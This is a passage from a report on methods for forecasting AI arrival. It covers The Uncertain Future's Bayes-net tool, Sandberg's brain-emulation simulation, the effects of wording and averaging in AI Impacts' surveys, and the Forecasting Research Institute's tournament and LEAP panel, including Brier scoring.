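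Users then estimated the chance of a nuclear war or other disaster big enough to set back science, and how much embryo selection and other ways of raising human intelligence would speed up research. If enhanced scientists produced ten extra years of progress by 2050, for instance, AI due in 2060 would arrive in 2050. The last graph showed the probability that either AI or such a disaster would have occurred by each year up to 2070.

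The tool's formal method was the continuous-time Bayes net. An ordinary Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain variables, with arrows showing which ones directly affect which others. *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2002) extended this to events that can happen at any moment. Each variable changes at a rate that depends on the current state of the variables that affect it. In one of the paper's examples, people start eating after half an hour on average if they are hungry, and after 100 hours if they are not.

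The rate at which AI arrives can depend on hardware, just as the rate of eating depends on hunger. Suppose AI arrives at a rate of 0.02 a year while computers are too weak and 0.1 a year once they are strong enough. If the hardware is ready in ten years, the chance of AI within twenty is 1 − e^−(10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.1), or 70 per cent. If the hardware takes fifteen years, the chance falls to 55 per cent. The released tool mostly used a simpler calculation that found the probability of each condition for each year and multiplied them.

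### Finding the disagreement

Rayhawk and colleagues claimed that if Bob disagrees with Jane about AI, the two can find the particular beliefs that cause their disagreement and discuss those. Suppose both think AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a given year if hardware growth continues, and a 20 per cent chance if it stalls. Jane gives continued growth a 90 per cent chance and Bob gives it 30 per cent. Their overall forecasts are:

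- Jane: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47
- Bob: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

As in the earlier example of a chip slowdown, the whole gap between the two forecasts comes from hardware. The two forecasters differ by 60 points on whether hardware growth will continue, and they agree that continued growth changes the probability of AI by 30 points. Multiplying these (0.60 × 0.30) gives the 18-point gap. They can therefore compare their evidence about chips instead of arguing about AI. New data on chips will also start to settle their disagreement long before anyone can score the AI forecast.

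This gets harder with two more people, Carol and Dan, who both think continued hardware growth would help less than Jane and Bob think it would.

| Forecaster | Chance that growth continues | Chance of AI if it does | Chance of AI if it stalls | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 90% | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Bob | 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Carol | 90% | 30% | 20% | 29% |
| Dan | 30% | 30% | 20% | 23% |

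Bob and Carol give the same overall forecast, although they disagree about both chips and AI. Jane and Dan are 24 points apart. Splitting the forecast shows them what they disagree about, but it doesn't give each disagreement a fixed share of the gap, because the shares depend on which view is changed first. If Jane adopts Dan's view of chips first, her forecast drops by 18 points, and adopting his view of AI then takes off another 6. If she adopts his view of AI first, her forecast drops by 18 points, and his view of chips takes off only 6.

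### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Anders Sandberg, who had questioned Moravec's brain estimate in 1998, later applied the same approach to a narrower milestone. Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running software that reproduces its functions one to one. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their assumed ranges. Each of his 100,000 runs drew:

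- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, which determined the compute requirement
- a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely
- a future path for computing power per dollar
- a start within 30 years for large-scale scanning research, and then a development time of around ten years
- the time neuroscientists would need to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years

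In each run, emulation arrived when hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready, so its date depended on the slowest of the three.

For each run, Sandberg projected Moore's law by picking historical data points at random, allowing repeats, and fitting an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. By 2100, the middle 90 per cent of these curves spanned a factor of more than 10³⁷ in computing power per dollar. He also tried an older set of price data and an exponential curve with no ceiling.

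| Hardware projection | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data published in 2006 | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, data published in 2001 | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The dates leave out the runs in which emulation never arrived, which makes the older data look more favourable than they are. With every run included, the newer data give a 40 per cent chance of emulation by 2064, and the older data give 37 per cent by 2074. Sandberg warned against taking the 20 per cent of runs without emulation as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. That figure follows from current guesses about the brain and current trends in computing.

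Removing the ceiling on hardware delayed the median by 51 years, which seems backwards. This happened because the exponential curve followed the average growth rate over the whole record, while the S-curve could follow the faster growth after 2000. For the next few decades, the growth rate Sandberg inferred from past data mattered more than whether growth would eventually stop.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of the runs with the newer data, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Faster chips would not bring emulation forward in the runs where neuroscience or scanning came last. Sandberg pointed out that if neuroscience is the obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of apparent stagnation, so someone tracking chip prices would get no warning.

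### What splitting can get wrong

Splitting a forecast does not necessarily make it more accurate. The developers of The Uncertain Future recommended splitting as a second way to reach an answer, which users could compare with their overall impression. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two studies in which people broke an estimate into factors and multiplied them. This improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. The brain's computing power is also extreme and uncertain. The year AI arrives is uncertain but not an extreme number, so the finding supports splitting the hardware estimate more than splitting the date.

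MacGregor later warned, in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but someone who is optimistic about technology in general might set each of three factors 20 per cent too high, making their product 73 per cent too high.

The events may also be linked. The developers treated hardware and brain knowledge as independent, but they acknowledged that a working model will need more of both if it has to copy individual neurons. In the earlier example, if brain knowledge arrives by 2040 only in futures where the hardware does too, the chance of having both is 30 per cent, not 18, and the chance of brain-based AI rises from 16 to 27 per cent. But if designed AI also arrives only in futures with brain-based AI, the chance of either kind falls from 37 to 27 per cent. Ignoring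 correlations can therefore make a forecast too low at one stage and too high at the next. Sandberg's model also leaves out a link, since a finer level of detail raises the computing requirement in a run but not the time needed for scanning.

Users could change the numbers but not the list of questions. One user who posted results online thought a small nuclear exchange might speed up research by raising military budgets, but found no way to enter this. Users also couldn't enter a growing budget. The program drew one budget for the best-funded project and kept it fixed until 2070, and Sandberg did the same within each run. Chips and the compute requirement therefore had far more influence on the date than they would if spending rose, as it has in AI since 2020. The program also left out the possibility that AI progress could speed up chip development, which some later models include.

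The ready-made answers included some of the developers' own beliefs. Moravec's 1998 figure of 100 trillion operations a second was a hardware requirement, but the developers offered it as a view about when designed AI would arrive. They translated it into a distribution centred on 2020, with about two-thirds of the probability between 2012 and 2028.

The choice with the largest effect was not to split the forecast for designed AI into separate beliefs. Users who changed their minds about Moore's law therefore changed only their forecast for brain-based AI. In the earlier example, halving the chance of enough hardware by 2040 lowers the overall forecast only from 37 to 31 per cent, because the 25 per cent for designed AI stays the same. Yet the leading AI systems of 2026 are designed AI by this definition, and their developers have relied on huge increases in computing power. Jane and Bob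 could have used the tool to trace a disagreement about brain emulation to their beliefs about hardware, but for designed AI it would have shown only that they had guessed different dates.

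## Surveys of AI researchers: how wording moves the date by decades

The Uncertain Future asked its users directly when designed AI would arrive. Surveys have asked hundreds or thousands of AI researchers much the same question, and the answers depend heavily on its wording. In October 2023, researchers' combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the organisers asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

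### What "when will it arrive?" leaves open

The research group AI Impacts lists 20 surveys about human-level AI in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated in 2024). In the oldest, from 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when they expected a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected one by 1992, nearly another third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. Later organisers asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, or when computers would simulate every aspect of it. One of these surveys had a median between 2030 and 2050, and another had a median after 2056.

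Respondents first have to interpret the milestone, which surveys have defined in different ways. Attendees at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts was concerned that people had read earlier definitions as requiring only a fairly low level of performance, and its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used a stricter one.

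Respondents asked when a milestone will arrive also have to decide how likely it should be by the date they give. In the 2023 survey, the combined answers put a 10 per cent chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and a 90 per cent chance by 2186. Someone with those beliefs could give any of the three years as the arrival date, so two people who agreed completely could give answers 159 years apart.

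Forecasts also depend on whether respondents allow for wars, depressions and bans. Some organisers told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, but others left them to decide whether to allow for one. Finally, a machine may be able to do a job for years before employers use it, so a respondent who is thinking of adoption will give a later date than one thinking of ability.

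Most of the people whose predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected had answered this sort of open question or volunteered a date, and few gave a probability or a definition. They most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. This looks like a habit of choosing a date that feels near but safe, though Michie's respondents, whose median forecast was 50 years, didn't share it.

### One curve, two sets of questions

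AI Impacts fixed most of these things in advance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the first edition of the AI Impacts survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the next two editions. In 2023 the organisers expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal.

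| Edition | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A response rate of 15 per cent could bias the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. It also compared people who answered with people who didn't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for that would make the forecast date somewhat earlier,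 whereas the warning about optimists implies that it should be later.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) randomly assigned half its respondents to fixed-probabilities questions and half to fixed-years questions. The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of HLMI, while the fixed-years group estimated the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years.

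Both sets of questions are about the same curve. Let F(*t*) be the probability that HLMI exists within *t* years. The fixed-years group reports F(10), F(20) and F(40). The fixed-probabilities group reports the values of *t* at which F(*t*) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who believes F(20) is 0.5 should answer "50 per cent" when asked about 20 years, and "20 years" when asked about a 50 per cent probability. In 2018, Grace and colleagues called the two formats logically equivalent, but observed that respondents did not treat them that way.

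Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians for HLMI:

| Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance in 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Half of one group expected the chance to reach 50 per cent within 20 years. The other group, asked for the chance within 20 years, gave a median of 30 per cent, when consistent answers would have given about 50. Since random assignment should have given both groups the same mix of opinions, the question format must have produced most of the difference.

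AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and averaged them. The average reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, for the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years, in 2057, for the fixed-years group. The survey's best-known result, 2047, comes from weighting the two formats equally, because nobody knows which is more accurate. If AI Impacts had used only one format, as earlier surveys did, that date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

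Questions about specific jobs show the same effect. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85 per cent of respondents said the chance would reach 50 per cent by that year or earlier.

The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. That fall still reflects a change of opinion, because AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in both years and mixed the formats in the same way. Even the fixed-years group gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Another team surveyed the field in 2019, but its dates are hard to compare with the others because, as AI Impacts noted, it changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

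### Every task or every occupation

A much larger gap separates the two milestones in AI Impacts' surveys. HLMI exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives once they can do the same for every occupation. For both milestones, the organisers told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think of feasibility, not adoption.

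Respondents to the 2023 survey put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in each of the other surveys. But an occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see what occupation could be left once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI or before it.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a disruption would then give later dates for full automation, where nothing told them to leave it out. But the disruption would have to be almost certain. The fixed-years group's median for HLMI within 20 years was 30 per cent, and for full automation it was 2 per cent. If the milestones are really the same, then

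P(no disruption in 20 years) ≤ 0.02 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.07

For the missing condition to explain the whole gap, a typical respondent would therefore have to believe there was at least a 93 per cent chance of a major disruption to science within two decades. AI Impacts reported that the two figures in 2016 were 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which would require a 99.9 per cent chance. The condition probably explains only a little of the gap.

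The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences, so many were thinking about work much like their own just before they answered. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because respondents also gave later dates for AI research, one of the four jobs everyone was asked about, than for HLMI. In 2016, North American respondents gave AI research an even chance of being automated within 124 years, Europeans within 80 and Asians within 109, while the combined estimate for HLMI was 45 years. Yet HLMI would do every task better than people, including AI research.

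In their 2024 preprint of the 2022 and 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They also suggest that people may take "full automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced the workers, despite the instruction. Either interpretation would push the date for occupations later. Interviews with respondents who had answered both questions could show how often this happens, but AI Impacts gave each person only one of them.

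Most readers have seen only the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Seven quoted a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Anchors, formats and unsettled beliefs

Anchoring could account for some of the difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65.

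Survey respondents have better reason to treat the numbers in the question as a hint. If they are asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, they may assume that these cover the reasonable range and spread moderate probabilities across them. Asking for the years when the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent makes them name a year by which HLMI is nearly certain, which suggests that it will become so at some point. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 40 and 80. If the two groups gave different chances for 20 years, the choice of years must be influencing the answers.

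Experiments on answer formats have found even larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others that asked college graduates to estimate the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Answers to two versions of the question differed nearly a million-fold, and people gave much lower numbers when they had seen example odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to numbers than most graduates. Psychologists have also found differences between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers in other kinds of forecasting, but they have not established which format to trust.

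Anchoring has the most effect on people who don't already have an answer. A respondent who had thought carefully about HLMI might have something like the curve F(*t*) in mind and read points off it. Most respondents probably had no such curve and made up their answers from cues in the wording. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on these dates is "undefined or unstable", and that some of the spread may not be disagreement.

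The change between 2022 and 2023 fits this view. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and full automation 48, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these tasks were less than ten years off, so their dates could not move as far, but the drop was smaller even in proportion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, is another possible reason for the difference. Researchers may have learned more from it about general ability than about specific tasks such as folding laundry.

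AI Impacts also tried a question about the past. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and what fraction *f* of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continues at the same pace, then

years still to go = years worked × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

If a researcher has seen their area cover a fifth of the distance to human level in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at that rate. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years. This method draws on what researchers have seen for themselves and doesn't ask them to predict the future. But it depends on a rough impression of how far away human level is, and it covers only the tasks in one area. Robin Hanson had earlier put a similar question to about ten experts. Nearly all of them thought their fields had covered less than 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, which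 implies more than 180 years remaining by the same formula.

| What AI Impacts asked in 2023 | Years ahead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| Past progress in the respondent's own area, continued | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| Full automation of labour, both formats combined | 93 | 2116 |

### How averaging hides disagreement

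AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, the two-parameter gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. It picks the parameter values that minimise the squared error in the three probabilities. It then takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The published date for the whole group is the year when this mean reaches 50 per cent.

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave an event a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. Such poor fits misrepresent some individuals but have little effect on the overall date. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group's result hardly changed.

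AI Impacts averages probabilities because averaging the years would give absurd results. It recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years, and a handful of such answers raised the mean wait for a 90 per cent chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years, compared with a median of 50 years.

Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent, so few researchers gave an answer near the average. The average alone doesn't show this split. If five people are sure a milestone will arrive within 20 years and five are sure it will take more than a century, their mean probability that it will arrive by any year in between is 50 per cent. The mean would be the same if all ten had answered 50 per cent.

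Opinions on HLMI were less clearly split, but they varied widely. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70 per cent of the probabilities given for HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4 to 75 per cent. Some of the variation was geographic. In 2016, the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

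The graphs in the AI Impacts papers can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The 95 per cent confidence band around the average is narrow because so many people answered, and it measures only how precisely the survey estimated that average. A band that held 95 per cent of the individual curves would fill nearly the whole graph. Grace and colleagues explain in a caption that the band shrank in 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers had come to agree. They also plot a random selection of individual curves, but readers can't easily judge the spread from those.

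Adamczewski prefers to shade the middle half of the curves. He also combines tasks and occupations into one forecast, giving each equal weight, and takes the median probability for each year. This gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1 per cent and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. He has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but the choice makes a large difference late in the curve. With means, the chance doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843.

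### If hardware had improved half as fast

The survey also asked how much AI progress depends on hardware and other inputs. Respondents imagined a past decade with half as much researcher effort, funding, work on training data or progress in algorithms, and estimated how much less AI would have advanced in each case.

In the hardware question of its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts stated that the cost of computing hardware had fallen 20-fold "over the last n years" and asked respondents to imagine that it had fallen only fivefold, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. It left *n* blank, but if price-performance grows 1.4x a year, a 20-fold fall takes about nine years. A fivefold fall over the same period means growth of 1.2x a year. Those are the two rates in the table near the start of this report.

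In 2023, respondents thought slower hardware improvement would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues see these fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress.

The ranking is less informative than it looks, because the cuts were not the same size. By the end of the imagined period, hardware would have cost four times as much as it really did, so a laboratory with the same budget could have bought only a quarter of the computing power, whereas halving its funding would have left it with half. The questionnaire's example answers could also have served as anchors. One example for hardware was 75 per cent, while the only one for funding, data and algorithms was 20 per cent. The examples can't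 fully explain the ranking, since researcher effort had an example of 50 per cent and still came near the bottom. Unusually many people also answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

An answer to the hardware question can be turned into a delay if the rest of the journey depends on hardware as much as the last decade did. When progress is slower by a fraction *x*, the remaining wait is longer by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). Starting from the 24 years that respondents expected in 2023, the dates would be:

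- 20 per cent less progress: 30 years, or 2053
- 50 per cent less progress: 48 years, or 2071
- 75 per cent less progress: 96 years, or 2119

These dates are only illustrations. AI Impacts asked how slower hardware would have affected past AI progress and, separately, when HLMI would arrive, but it never asked when HLMI would arrive if chips improved more slowly. The dates respondents gave reflect their own expectations about chips, and nobody can now separate the two.

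The HLMI question did make the forecast conditional on science suffering no major negative disruption, but it gave no rule for deciding whether that condition had been met. A world war would presumably count. A stall in chip manufacturing might count for one respondent but not for another, who would allow for it by giving a later date. The wording also leaves unclear whether the 2047 forecast would still apply if governments deliberately slowed or stopped the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping it.

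### Dates from October 2023

The 2023 edition appears to be the latest with published dates. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in the *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". The 2047 date therefore reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The date had just shifted by 13 years after one eventful year, so there is little reason to assume it has stayed the same in the three years since.

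Recent forecasts by experts have tended to be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts had expected less progress than occurred, though they did better than the public and than forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. Soon after a Forecasting Research Institute survey closed, a model reached the score on one hard programming benchmark that the panel's median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. These errors concern specific abilities in the near future, and they don't show how wrong the HLMI date is.

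The 2023 results give a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, the earliest HLMI date they include. If 2027 passes without HLMI, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because it gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance.

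## Forecasting panels and markets: questions with a date, a test and a condition

AI Impacts defined HLMI but named no test or judge to decide whether it had arrived, so even in 2047 people could disagree about whether its respondents had been right. Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction markets specify in advance how each question will be decided, so the forecasts can be scored later.

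### From a loose claim to a score

"Even if chips improve slowly, AI will soon do a month's programming on its own" is hard to prove wrong. Its author can always reply that chips improved faster than they had in mind, or that "soon" isn't over yet. Here is a version that somebody could score, with numbers made up for illustration:

- Milestone: an AI model that completes software tasks of 160 skilled-human working hours with 80 per cent success
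- Date: 31 December 2030
- Resolution rule: by that date METR has published a task time horizon of at least 160 hours, at 80 per cent success, for any model. If METR has stopped measuring, three researchers named in advance decide.
- Condition: by Epoch AI's measure, the price-performance of AI chips grows by no more than 20 per cent a year, on average, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029
- Probability: 70 per cent
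- If the condition fails: the forecast is void

The condition ends a year before the milestone date, so everyone knows during 2030 whether the forecast still counts.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible.

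| Chip growth, 2026 to 2029 | Milestone reached by the end of 2030? | Score for a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 15% a year | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 40% a year | Yes or no | None, because the forecast is void |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent and says so expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying either 90 or 50 per cent would raise it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and says *p* expects *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Rules with this property are called proper. If the error were not squared, this forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 100 per cent.

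The chance that a forecast will be void doesn't change which answer is best, but it does weaken the incentive to find it. If the condition has only a 5 per cent chance of being met, the forecaster will probably never get a score and has little reason to think hard. Judging a forecaster's skill also takes many questions rather than one, since events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten.

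### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute put many such questions to 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on threats to humanity, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

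The organisers also paid bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast. Some questions run to 2100, so the organisers wanted to test whether this skill could identify reliable forecasters early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

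By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
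| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' had 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

The participants were cautious about some technologies but overestimated progress in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

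Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited the formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

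The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero for every risk. The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far has been unable to do so.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that the institute started in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, is due to answer five or six questions a month for at least three years. In the first three rounds it had 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people keep answering, changes in the results reflect changes in their views.

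Experts get $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. AI Impacts paid its respondents the same regardless of accuracy. Panelists see the resolution rule and past figures before they answer. For example, the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars will be taken from the companies' financial reports, or decided by at least three outside experts if the reports are missing. For most quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. About half of the total variation in these forecasts came from individual panelists' uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement between them.

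People who accept such an invitation may be unusual. Among the experts who responded, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Only 8 per cent worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups and found that this barely changed the results, though weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

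### What "23 per cent" meant

One question in the first round came closest to asking how fast AI would progress overall. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take such a person up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. In December 2030 the institute will resolve the question by having the panel vote on which scenario best matches AI's abilities.

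On average, experts answered 23 per cent for rapid progress, 28 per cent for slow progress and 49 per cent for moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and seeing three ambitious ones might have raised everyone's expectations. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

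One of the report's co-authors replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some respondents had said AI had already reached the slow scenario. The co-author accepted that the report should have said "best matching" and defended the three scenarios as a compromise between completeness and length. The reply answers the complaint about the missing option but not the one about anchoring. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to show some panelists a different set of scenarios.

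The second objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, and a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that 30 per cent of panelists will choose "slow" should answer 30, and so should someone whose best guess is 30.

The blogger titotal worked through an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" with 90 per cent probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20 per cent probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

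0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

So a panelist who believes 23 per cent should put the probability of the panel's verdict at 36 per cent. If the 90 and 20 are shares of the vote, the expected share is also 36 per cent, which is the best answer when the institute scores by squared error. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20, the share in the more likely case. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out after reading three and a half pages of scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress.

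The institute corrected its text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It kept the question because it can score predictions of a vote but not a panelist's private opinion about progress. Its research director, Ezra Karger, added that asking for a prediction of the vote separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what they expect their colleagues to say. titotal replied that someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50 per cent chance and someone who thinks the panel votes at random could give the same number, and suggested asking panelists for both their own probability and a prediction of the vote.

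In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave a different group much the same scenarios and asked for the probability that a panel of experts would pick each one. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14 per cent on average and the slow one 39 per cent. These answers are more cautious than LEAP's, but both the people and the wording differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

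### The year 2050, if it happens this century

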